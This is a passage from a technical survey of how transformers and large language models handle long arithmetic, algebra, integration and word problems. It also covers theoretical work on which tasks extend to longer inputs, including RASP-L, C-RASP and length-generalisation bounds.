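Bai and colleagues studied what the gradual method teaches a model that ordinary training does not. They trained a transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, using two layers and four attention heads per layer, the smallest size that could learn the task. The model scored 100% when the steps were gradually removed during training. When trained on answers only, it got about 81% of the digits right but no more than about 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model trained the same way did no better.

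The second model quickly learned to get the two lowest digits and the highest one right, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the highest, although by then they were the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled on a solution that worked for the easy digits and could not be improved by small changes.

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer to find out which inputs each model used. In the successful model, the middle digits of the answer responded to all the input digits they should depend on, but in the other model they did not respond to all of them. The column total $\hat c_k$ could also be read much more accurately from the successful model's internal state than from the other's.

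In the successful model's first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each operand, and the model stores information about their product at the current position in the text. When the model writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the relevant products from the positions where they are stored. For the hundreds digit, for example, these are $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, along with the products that determine the carry.

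Bai and colleagues then tested their explanation. They trained the two-layer model on answers without written steps, and also had it predict the column total while writing each digit. For 37 × 925, the totals would be 35, 32, 72, 34 and 3. Predicting the totals raised accuracy on four-digit products from about 1% to 99%. This method supplies the intermediate result that the model had failed to learn from ordinary training, and Bai and colleagues say that it is specific to multiplication.

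The title of their paper is too strong, however. Deng and colleagues reached 29% on four-digit products with ordinary training of GPT-2 Small, though they used a pretrained model and ten times as many problems. MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model built for arithmetic, reached 95% on them without intermediate steps. A model trained only on four-digit products has no easy cases to start from, so the mix of short and long products in Shen and colleagues' training data, including about 8,000 products of single digits, may also have helped their model.

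### Fifty long examples

In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, relative position encodings extended addition from five digits to 15 but did not do the same for multiplication. Models trained on products of up to five digits by three learned them almost perfectly, but got none right when the first number had six digits. Even for multiplication by a single digit, accuracy was at most 12.2% when the other number had six digits and zero when it had seven.

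Jelassi and colleagues then tried priming, which means adding a few long problems to the training data. When they replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with problems that multiply a 35-digit number by a three-digit one, the model became almost perfect on both short and long problems. Fine-tuning a model on long problems after training it on short ones took about 1,000 long examples, 20 times as many, and the model lost its ability to multiply five-digit numbers.

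The model needed few long examples, but the number depended on digit length and training set size. It did not learn 35-digit products with fewer than 25 long examples, though ten were enough for six digits. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of long ones needed rose only from 30 to 100.

The longest test problems are no longer than the longest training problems, so this is not length generalisation in the usual sense. Jelassi and colleagues still use the term. They argue that the few long examples in training could not teach a model to multiply 35-digit numbers from nothing, because there are $9 \times 10^{34}$ such numbers, and that most of what the model knew about multiplication must have come from the short problems.

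But the model had not learned a rule for numbers of any length. After priming with 35-digit numbers, it could multiply those and short numbers, but not the lengths in between. When Jelassi and colleagues primed it with even lengths only, it failed on all the odd ones. A model that had learned how to continue from 32 digits to 34 would surely manage 33. The long examples seem to have taught it to apply its knowledge to one layout at a time. Priming with 500 examples spread over every length from six to 35 gave more than 95% accuracy at each length, so a known range can be covered with few examples, but this doesn't help with longer numbers.

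### Extending both numbers

In all these tests by Jelassi and colleagues, the second number stayed short. The team behind position coupling, which gives matching digits the same position number, later extended both numbers at once by combining that method with a scratchpad. In their format, the model's working for 37 × 925 has two stages:

| Stage | What the model writes | In ordinary order |
|---|---|---|
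| Multiply 37 by each digit | 581 + 470 + 333 | 185, 074, 333 |
| Add up the shifted results | 58100 > 52900 > 52243 | 00185, 00925, 34225 |

Every token also has three position numbers. One connects the digits of 37 with the digits of each row, another connects each digit of 925 with its row and the matching running total, and the third marks place value in the final addition. A model can use these position numbers to find the few digits it needs for the next token, however long the two factors are.

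The models were trained on numbers of up to ten digits. With a scratchpad, their median accuracy was at least 78.55% on products of up to 20 digits by 15 digits, for which the working takes about 870 tokens. Models with the same scratchpad but other position encodings got some products right up to 12 digits by 12 digits. Without the scratchpad, the models didn't learn the full range of products in the training data with any encoding, let alone longer ones.

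The same approach worked for sums of many numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, so each new total needs only the previous one and the next number. The models trained on two to ten numbers of up to ten digits. The best designs could add as many as 30 numbers of up to 30 digits with a median accuracy of at least 90%, while models that combined the scratchpad with other encodings failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits. The paper also proves that, for any given number of operands of any given length, a transformer with one layer and four heads can add them with an internal state that needs to grow only logarithmically.

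These are gains of one and a half to three times the trained length, with much of the procedure laid out in advance. The multiplication result is still notable because nobody had extended both operands together before.

### Is the difficulty in multiplication or in the layout?

Zichao Wei (2026), who is not the Wei of the debate on emergent abilities, disputes this diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. A pupil doing long multiplication never has to consider distant digits together, because each step involves neighbouring digits and a carry. On this view, distant digits matter only because researchers write both numbers in a single line and expect a network to produce each digit of the answer in a single step.

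Wei arranged the problem as a grid of binary digits instead. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains the product $a_i b_j$. At every step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up by place value, and carries move to the next row. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the place totals are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the units. Carrying turns them into 100011, which is 35. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

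A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits, or about 1,230 decimal digits, without a mistake in the 50 problems tested at that length. A small transformer given the same grid learned single steps perfectly, but errors dominated when it had to repeat those steps on larger grids.

The setup made the task much easier for the network. The grid already contained all the digit products, correctly arranged, so the network did not have to multiply. It also trained on the correct next state of the grid instead of on final answers. It learned only to move numbers and carry, and it did so in binary, where each digit product is 0 or 1.

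Wei's experiment shows that multiplication can be broken into local steps that a network repeats reliably. This is compatible with the claim by Bai and colleagues, which concerns transformers that must go from two lines of digits to an answer without intermediate steps. In that setting, the middle digits of the answer depend on distant inputs. Both accounts fit the success of scratchpads combined with position coupling, which leave the transformer with only a few relevant digits at each step. Wei's failed transformer suggests that a convenient layout is not enough if the network can't repeat its steps on larger inputs.

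### General models in 2026

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models on 10,000 multiplication problems, presented as text, images and, where possible, speech. They measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits. The score is 25 (5 × 5) for 37 × 925 but only 12 (6 × 2) for 300 × 400, whose zeros make most of the digit products trivial.

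Accuracy fell sharply as this number rose and was often close to zero once it passed 100, which is the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read the numbers in images and recognised them in speech correctly more than 99% of the time, so their mistakes came mainly from the calculation.

The best general models now do much better than that. GPT-6.1 Sol made only three mistakes in Mohsenvand's test, which included products of numbers with up to 20 digits. Two 20-digit numbers without zeros score 1,600 on Balter and colleagues' scale.

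## Algebra, nested expressions and sums of many terms

A calculation can also get longer by gaining terms, brackets or algebraic symbols while its numbers stay short. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues tested several such changes in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019). They wrote programs that generate school mathematics questions, based mainly on a national curriculum for pupils up to age 16. One question asks for $r$, given that $-42r + 27c = -1167$ and $130r + 4c = 372$ (the answer is 4). Others chain tasks, such as finding $g(h(f(x)))$ from three given functions.

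The programs produced 2 million training questions of each type. They also produced test questions within the training range, at most 2% of which could have appeared in the training data. A separate test used larger numbers, longer lists or more terms than the training questions. The models read each question as single characters and wrote the answer without intermediate steps. Saxton and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every character matched, so −30 + 54a scored zero when the expected answer was 54a − 30.

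The best model, a transformer with 30 million parameters, averaged 0.76 within the training range and 0.50 beyond it. Recurrent networks, which read one character at a time and update an internal state, averaged at most 0.58 and 0.43.

### Two averages over different questions

The transformer's two averages are 26 points apart, but they cover different sets of question types. The paper's appendix lists 39 basic question types within the training range and 15 beyond it. Five of those 15 involve rounding, place value or comparing numbers, which were easiest for the models. Factorising and testing for primes, which were among the hardest, count only towards the within-range average of 0.76. On matching question types, the drop could well have been more than 26 points.

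The models did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than those in training, but failed completely at sums with more terms than those in training.

Most experiments on longer numbers found the reverse. One possible reason is that the models trained on all the question types together, with questions of up to 160 characters, so they already had practice with later positions. But they had the same practice for sums with more terms, so unfamiliar positions probably don't explain why they failed on those.

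### Adding all the terms at once

The transformer got at least 90% of questions right when they only added and subtracted several numbers, and when they only multiplied and divided them. With all four operations and brackets, it got about 50%. The answers had the same spread of sizes in all three types, so large answers were not the cause. (The programs usually chose the answer first and worked back to a question, which kept the numbers manageable, so the 90% does not conflict with the failures on long products.)

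Saxton and colleagues inferred that the models had learned shallow tricks that work on many terms in parallel. In −34 + 53 − 936, each number contributes its own value regardless of the others, so a network can combine them all at once. Logarithms turn multiplication and division into the same kind of problem. But in (7 − 3) × (2 + 6), the model needs the value of each bracket before it can multiply. The models also did poorly on other questions that need intermediate values, such as evaluating polynomials.

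Such a trick would explain the failure on longer sums. A method that adds one number at a time to a running total can handle an eleventh number by repeating the same step, but a method that combines up to ten numbers at once has no step to repeat. Small transformers trained on sums of ten numbers have since managed sums of 30 by writing out running totals.

The models also failed on a much simpler sum, 1 + 1 + … + 1. They were right with up to six ones, answered 6 when there were seven, and gave other wrong answers beyond that. Training had included sums of up to ten numbers, though, and the models could add seven different numbers, as in −34 + 53 − 936 − 297 + 162 − 242 − 128. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation. They suggested that the models might add the numbers in groups and rely on differences between the numbers to keep the groups apart. This is hard to reconcile with their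 other suggestion, that the models add everything in parallel instead of working out subtotals. GPT-3's difficulty in copying long rows of one repeated digit looks similar to the failure on repeated ones.

All this evidence comes from the models' answers, not from examining their internal workings. Mixed expressions are also harder to read, since the model has to match brackets and apply the order of operations, which may account for part of the gap between 90% and 50%. One type of recurrent network did better when it had up to 16 extra steps before answering, which gives some support to the idea that the models lacked sequential computation. The models were also sensitive to details with no mathematical meaning. One transformer correctly answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but answered 69 without the full stop.

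### Integration as translation

Later that year, Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained an ordinary transformer that did extremely well at integration, a more advanced task that requires finding a function whose derivative is the given function. They also trained models to solve differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its derivatives.

They treated both tasks as translation from one string of symbols into another. They wrote each expression with every operator before the things it acts on, so 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets. They made integration problems for training in three ways. The "backward" method differentiated a random function, then used the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. The "forward" method generated random problems, had the algebra program SymPy integrate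 them, and discarded any that SymPy could not solve. The third method used integration by parts to build new pairs of problems and answers from known ones.

The model used beam search, which tracks several promising answers at once and returns a ranked list. Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if any answer on the list was correct. The table shows the percentage solved on 5,000 new problems of each kind.

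| Problem | First answer only | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration, forward problems | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Integration, backward problems | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Integration by parts | 96.8 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| First-order differential equations | 77.6 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| Second-order differential equations | 43.0 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

On 500 backward integration problems, the model's first answer was right 98.4% of the time, while the commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The comparison favoured the model because it had trained on problems from the same generator. The comparison also counted timeouts and wrong answers as equal failures, although *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) points out that only the transformer should produce wrong answers. Users can catch most of these by differentiating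 the answer, but this is an extra step.

The high scores depended on the test problems resembling the training problems. Even with 50 attempts, a model trained only on forward problems solved 17.2% of backward ones, and a model trained only on backward problems solved 27.5% of forward ones. The second model could not integrate functions as simple as $x^5 \sin x$, because its training problems were usually longer than their answers and it had learned that integration shortens an expression. Training on all three kinds of problem raised accuracy on forward ones to 94.3%.

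Integration may have suited the model better than arithmetic because much of it is recognising forms. For example, $yy'(y^2+1)^{-1/2}$ suggests an answer containing $\sqrt{y^2+1}$, whatever function $y$ is. Lample and Charton also used whole numbers between −5 and 5 in their random expressions, so the problems required little difficult arithmetic.

### Larger coefficients and longer expressions

*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested the version trained on all three kinds of problem and found failures on much simpler integrals. The model correctly integrated $26x^{42}$ but gave $8x^{43}$ for $88x^{42}$, instead of $\frac{88}{43}x^{43}$. With coefficients of up to 100, its first answer was wrong for 45.5% of problems of the form $kx^{42}$ and 28.2% of those of the form $k_1\cos(k_2x)$, both of which require division. It made no mistakes on $k_1\ln(k_2x)$,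 where it only has to copy the coefficients into the right places.

The model did worse as the coefficients grew, and on some kinds of function it failed almost every time. Large numbers were rare in its training data. In a sample of 200,000 training sequences, 99.4% of the positive whole numbers were between 1 and 100. As with GPT-J's multiplication, it is therefore hard to tell whether the model did worse because the numbers were large or because they were rare in training.

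Longer expressions allow a clearer test, because the training generator never used more than 15 operators. Welleck and colleagues raised that limit and left the rest of the generator unchanged. These are the percentages of problems the model failed:

| Operators | First answer wrong | All ten answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 37.1 | 24.4 |
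| 35 | 59.2 | 49.0 |

Accuracy fell steadily, without the collapse seen in many addition experiments. With ten attempts, the model still solved about half the problems at more than twice the size it was trained on.

The model did much worse at integrating sums of functions it could integrate separately. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so the model only needed to add the results. It integrated $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ correctly, but for $x^{209} + x^{764}$ it answered $\frac{1}{205}x^{205}$. Across 1,000 sums of two such powers, its first answer was wrong 84.9% of the time, and with four powers, 99.8% of the time. Welleck and colleagues repeated the test with problems from the model's validation set, keeping the sums within the trained length. The first answer was wrong for 15.0% of sums of two functions and 79.2% of sums of four, so length was not the only difficulty.

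Better search would not have prevented most of the errors. In 91.6% of its failures on forward problems of the kind it had trained on, the model scored its wrong first answer higher than the correct one. Some of its wrong answers were strangely complicated. For the integral of −33, which is −33x, the model gave $x^2 + x - (x+16)^2$, which simplifies to −31x − 256. This is nearly right, but it had not learned the rule for integrating constants, or at least did not apply it here.

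### Nested expressions in Llama models

Language models that write out steps could in principle avoid these difficulties by simplifying one bracket at a time. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024) tested this in *Assessing the Emergent Symbolic Reasoning Abilities of Llama Large Language Models*. They used Llama 2 Chat and two versions fine-tuned on mathematics, MAmmoTH and MetaMath, each with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

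In one set of problems, each operation took a short list of single digits and returned its minimum, its maximum or the last digit of its sum. The other set used addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers between −99 and 99, keeping only the last two digits of every intermediate result. Problems in both sets had one to four levels of nesting.

Average accuracy rose with model size on both sets, mostly because larger models did better on formulas with one or two levels of nesting. The largest models did hardly better than the smallest on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Fine-tuning on mathematics helped with simple formulas, but at four levels the fine-tuned models did about as well as ordinary Llama 2. Petruzzellis and colleagues concluded that the larger models had not learned to combine operations in a general way.

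Their test does not separate depth from the number of operations. A formula could branch in two places at each level, so an arithmetic problem with one level had one operation, while a problem with four levels could have up to 15. A model that got each operation right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 21% of formulas with 15 operations, even if it always followed the brackets correctly. The models also made many errors on single operations, mostly when reducing negative results to their last two digits. This unusual rule may therefore explain part of the failure at greater depth.

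### Algebra problems with altered numbers

Newer models solve longer algebra problems much more accurately than older ones. For *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) generated 35,368 variants of 100 university-level problems, such as integrals, limits and differential equations. Some variants included numbers of up to ten digits. Others were lengthened by inserting expressions equal to 1, such as $\sin^2(Ax) + \cos^2(Ax)$, which leave the answer unchanged. The table gives the percentage of problems each model answered correctly without running code, with SymPy for comparison.

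| Model | Original problems | Numbers inserted | Expressions equal to 1 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 72.6 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.8 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 32.3 | 9.3 |
| SymPy | 100 | 65.2 | 21.9 |

The first three are reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step work before they answer. They lost 10 to 16 points on the lengthened problems, whereas GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 lost about half their accuracy. Running code nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on problems with inserted numbers, to 61.3%, but did not help the strongest models.

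Shalyt and colleagues took the losses as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns. Some of their evidence supports this, since a few models did much worse even when the inserted numbers were all 1. But SymPy has memorised no exam questions and its accuracy fell too, so many of the variants are probably harder in themselves. (Its fall is somewhat exaggerated, because Shalyt and colleagues had used algebra programs to check the original problems.)

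The inserted numbers also test long arithmetic less than they seem to. A model could leave its answer as $e^{838310/4}$ without doing the division. The numerical check accepted any answer within 0.002% of the right value, so an error in the seventh digit of a ten-digit coefficient could pass.

### Word problems with numbers in the millions

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and found that the newest were nearly perfect on standard word problems, which require no judgement about the real-world situation. The numbers in such problems are usually small. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 94.9% of the numbers are below 1,000.

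In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) took 100 GSM8K questions with one- and two-digit numbers and made 50 versions of each at six levels of number size, from new numbers of the same length up to numbers between 1 and 10 million. They usually enlarged only one side of a multiplication, so the products stayed manageable. To separate errors of method from errors of calculation, they had GPT-4o turn each wrong solution into a program that followed the same steps. If the program gave the right answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. A manual check of 200 classifications found three mistakes.

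The table gives both kinds of error as percentages of all answers.

| Model | Method, same length | Method, millions | Calculation, same length | Calculation, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

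The rise in calculation errors is unsurprising, but most models also chose the wrong method more often, even though the required steps were the same. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that large numbers are unfamiliar in this kind of problem. The absurd stories that result, such as one in which a woman teaches 3,124,213 dance classes every weekday, might also confuse a model. But when four of the smaller models had 48 attempts at each question, they found the right method at least once about as often with numbers in the millions as with small numbers.

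A number's difficulty depends on more than its size, because trailing zeros add length without adding much calculation. *Characterizing arithmetic length generalization performance in large language models*, a student project by Rai, Peddaputha and Gupta, found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B coped with round numbers such as 480,000 in GSM8K problems but had trouble with shorter, less round numbers such as 48,346.

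The reasoning model o3-mini showed no clear decline, though Shrestha and colleagues gave it only 100 problems per level. Its average answer grew from 288 tokens to 580, partly because longer numbers take more tokens to write. Newer models should have even less trouble with the arithmetic, since GPT-6.1 Sol did well on far longer numbers.

Irrelevant information still caused some errors in strong models in 2025. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lengthened word problems by inserting sentences with numbers from unrelated problems. With two inserted sentences for every original one, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 97.4% to 93.9% for OpenAI's o3, from 97.2% to 94.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 63.5% to 12.0% for the small model Gemma 2 2B. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, o3 fell from 88.7% to 80.7%. The required calculations had not changed,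 so these losses came from deciding which numbers to use.

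## Theories of which arithmetic tasks extend to longer inputs

Some setting of a transformer's parameters may add numbers correctly at every length, yet training may never reach it. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) showed that such a setting exists by writing an addition program and compiling it directly into transformer weights, without training. The result is a looped transformer with relative positions, which adds numbers of up to $N$ digits in $N + 2$ passes. It made no mistakes on a sample of sums with numbers of 1 to 50 digits.

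Shaw and colleagues removed every rule and condition that this program didn't need to get all sums of up to three digits right, and what remained still added numbers of any length. So neither the design of transformers nor the content of short sums rules out a general method. But a model that sees only problems and answers could also learn many other programs that fit the same sums.

Shaw and colleagues trained models on parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones), not on addition. One of their parity programs goes through the string one digit at a time and flips a running answer at every 1. Another counts all the ones at once and looks up whether the total is even. They trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 digits, and all of them behaved like the counting program. The transformers worked on some longer strings but failed when a string had more ones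 than any in training. The network could also represent the step-by-step program, but training on answers alone did not produce it. When the researchers instead trained part of the network on every intermediate value of that program, with relative positions, it worked at all the lengths they tested, up to 40.

### Programs that work at every length

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer can still do on inputs longer than those it was trained on. They suggested that transformers tend to learn methods that are simple for a transformer, which may differ from those that are simple for a person or an ordinary computer. For example, sorting takes a loop in most programming languages, but a transformer can do it by repeating one operation, finding the smallest item on the list that is larger than the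 one it has just written.

To measure this kind of simplicity, they adapted RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate the layers of a transformer. Their version, RASP-L, allows only operations they expected a transformer to learn in a form that works at all lengths. RASP-L programs cannot loop or branch. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. A model could learn position vectors that let it halve positions in a 20-token input, but those vectors would probably not work for 50 tokens.

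According to the conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned a task at its training lengths will probably also do it on longer inputs if three conditions hold: a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes how, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

Ordinary addition fails the second condition. A program for column addition has to halve a length to find where the second number starts, then look up digits at calculated positions. It also loops through the columns from right to left, while a transformer reads from left to right.

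Index hints remove the need to calculate positions. With hints and a reversed answer, 88 + 842 = 930 becomes

a0b0c8d8 + a0b8c4d2 = d0c3b9a0.

After writing the marker c, the model finds the earlier c's and reads the digits that follow them, 8 and 4. The units column totalled 10, so the model adds the carried 1 to get 13 and writes 3. Finding an earlier copy of a token and reading what comes next is a single short operation in RASP-L. The model writes one token at a time, so generating the answer replaces the loop.

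With hints, addition in the usual order can also be written as a RASP-L program, but the program is much longer because it has to compute carries from columns it has not yet written.

### Tests of the conjecture

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks, with 20 random seeds for each experiment. They had found short RASP-L programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying a string without repeats, and the models handled longer inputs on all four. The models failed on longer inputs for addition, parity and copying a string made of only two different tokens, tasks for which the researchers had found no short program. On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

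The two copying tasks are the most informative comparison because they have the same instruction. If every token is different, the model can find its place in the input by looking up the token it has just written, but if tokens repeat, it has to keep track of its position.

Zhou and colleagues used models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. They placed the training examples at random points in a long input so that every position vector would be trained. The models still failed at plain addition on longer numbers, so untrained position vectors were not the only cause.

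One study of addition with index hints tested models on random 50-digit sums and on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. A three-digit example of the second kind is 381 + 619 = 1000. The study tried training on random sums and on sums with a balanced mix of short and long carry chains.

| Training sums | Order of the answer | Extends to random sums | Extends to the longest carry chains |
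|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual | Yes | No |
| Random | Reversed | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced | Usual | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced | Reversed | Yes | Yes |

The single failure is consistent with the third condition. Random sums rarely contain long carry chains, so a program that ignores distant carries fits them well and is shorter than the correct one. With random training sums and reversed answers, most runs were perfect on the longest carry chains once the training numbers exceeded 40 digits. This extended the length by about a quarter, much less than later position encodings made possible.

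The conjecture also correctly predicted that some scratchpads would make models worse on longer inputs. For finding the most frequent token, Zhou and colleagues designed intermediate steps that look natural to people but require a longer RASP-L program than the task itself. Models that wrote these steps did worse on longer inputs than models that answered directly. For parity, a scratchpad with index hints and a running answer worked on strings of 50 digits, but a scratchpad with the number of ones did not.

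The conjecture is not precise enough to predict how many digits a model can handle. Zhou and colleagues classed tasks as hard when they could not find a short program for them, but one may exist. They also think finding the shortest program for a set of training data is probably intractable, so nobody can determine in advance how varied the data must be.

Another objection is that a transformer will not necessarily learn a short program just because one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests this is because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together. The parity experiments by Shaw and colleagues give the objection some support. After they removed unnecessary rules, the step-by-step program had 7 rules and the counting program had 31, yet trained models behaved like the counting program, which needs fewer layers. This is not a direct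 counterexample, because RASP-L excludes loops and therefore the step-by-step program, but it does show that the prediction depends on how one measures simplicity.

### A theorem about an idealised learner

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for a hypothetical learner, not for real training. For each length $n$, the learner considers the transformers that can read $n$ tokens and are right on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. It picks one with nearly the lowest complexity, a score that includes the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the parameters.

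The theorem applies when one fixed method performs the task at every length and uses positions only in limited ways. The method may follow a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, or look a fixed short distance back. For large enough $n$, the theorem guarantees that a learner that has seen inputs of up to $n/2$ tokens will choose a method that is right on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens. This is because the complexity score leaves only finitely many methods, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. Once the examples are long enough to expose all those mistakes, they rule out every wrong method.

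Addition of numbers of any length falls outside this guarantee. A method that uses positions in these limited ways can pass only about $C \log N$ bits of information from the first half of a $2N$-token input to the second, where $C$ does not depend on $N$. The first half of an addition problem is roughly the first number, and the model needs all of its digits, which contain about 3.3 bits each. Doubling the length doubles the information needed but adds only a fixed amount to what can pass, so no such method can add numbers that are long enough.

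The theorem assumes a perfect fit to all short inputs and a search for the least complex model, but real training provides neither. It covers only models with learned absolute positions or no position encoding, so it does not rule out success with relative encodings or with the position numbers that line up matching digits. It also leaves unknown how long the training inputs must be.

Huang and colleagues tested the theorem's predictions with C-RASP, a language of programs that work mainly by counting earlier tokens. The theorem's guarantee covers any task that a C-RASP program can solve. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150, using 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings that follow simple rules). Models succeeded on longer inputs for all 13 languages for which they found programs, and failed for the four that they proved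 have none. However, they chose the training settings by accuracy on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so the successes show that some setting works on longer inputs, but not that every ordinary training run will.

### Shift symmetry and remainders

In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) base their predictions on properties of the arithmetic operations. Addition has a shift symmetry. For example, 8 + 9 = 17 and 800 + 900 = 1700, so moving both numbers two places to the left moves the answer two places as well. This means one rule works in every column. Relative positions suit such a rule, and Xu and colleagues predict that models with them will extend addition to longer numbers. Multiplication lacks this symmetry, since 8 × 9 = 72 but 800 × 900 = 720,000, where the answer moves four places instead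 of two.

An earlier version of the work, *Relating the Seemingly Unrelated* (2024), proves that absolute positions fail. If a model trains on adding numbers of up to four digits, the fifth digit from the right in every answer is either a carried 1 or absent, so the model learns never to write anything else there. The proof implies that on longer sums the model will ignore every digit above the fourth in each number. For 11,234 + 15,678, it would answer 6,912, the sum of 1,234 and 5,678.

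This mistake explains a puzzle Jelassi and colleagues had found in modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Models extended it to longer numbers when the modulus was 100 but not when it was 101. The table shows the same sum using all the digits, the last four digits of each number, and the last two.

| Sum | Total | Remainder modulo 100 | Remainder modulo 101 |
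|---|---|---|---|
| 11,234 + 15,678 | 26,912 | 12 | 46 |
| 1,234 + 5,678 | 6,912 | 12 | 44 |
| 34 + 78 | 112 | 12 | 11 |

The last two digits determine a number's remainder modulo 100, so a model can ignore the extra digits in a longer input and still answer correctly. The remainder modulo 101 depends on every digit. The same holds for modular multiplication, and the type of position encoding makes no difference in either case. Success with modulus 100 is therefore no evidence that a model can handle longer numbers.

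The theory overestimates how well models extend ordinary addition to longer numbers. Its proof assumes that the model already uses the right two digits when it writes each column, but finding those digits is the step that most often fails. Models with relative position encodings extended addition well when Jelassi and colleagues padded all the numbers to the same length, but hardly at all in experiments without such help.

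Xu and colleagues also predict that a model with absolute positions, trained only on sums with at least one number of the maximum length, can add shorter numbers. But when Lee and colleagues trained a NanoGPT model on one-digit and three-digit sums, it failed on two-digit sums. One likely reason is that the proof treats a short number as a long one with leading zeros, while in NanoGPT's data a missing digit shifted the position of every digit after it.

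### How long the training examples must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates of the training length that the theorem of Huang and colleagues had left open. They asked how long the inputs must be so that two models that agree on all of them also nearly agree on everything longer. Their proof replaces a long input with a short one that contains the tokens relevant to attention in almost the same proportions. Both models treat the short input nearly as they treat the long one, so if they agree on the first, they must nearly agree on the second. For one-layer models with limited numerical precision, a sufficient length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

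$$2^{p/\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta^7\,|\Sigma|^6 \left(\frac{L\,\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

Here $p$ is the precision in bits, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between different attention scores, $L$ a measure of the size of the parameters, $\Delta$ the period of the position pattern, $|\Sigma|$ the number of different tokens, $\tau$ the distance over which relative position matters, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. More complicated methods thus need longer examples. The formula gives a length that is always enough, but this may be far more than a particular task needs, so the numbers are of little practical use. With only 13 different tokens, enough for the digits and a few signs, $|\Sigma|^6$ is already about 4.8 million.

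*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) later reported that no procedure can compute the required length for every C-RASP program. For a restricted version of C-RASP with finite precision, the bound exists but grows exponentially. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) explains that researchers still want such bounds because the scaling laws that predict a model's loss from its size and data do not predict whether it will extend to longer inputs.

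Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, added the number of examples to the calculation. They studied models with fixed precision and no position encoding. Below a threshold length $C$, their result gives no guarantee, however many examples the model sees. Above it, the bound on the error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N \cdot a(K)},$$

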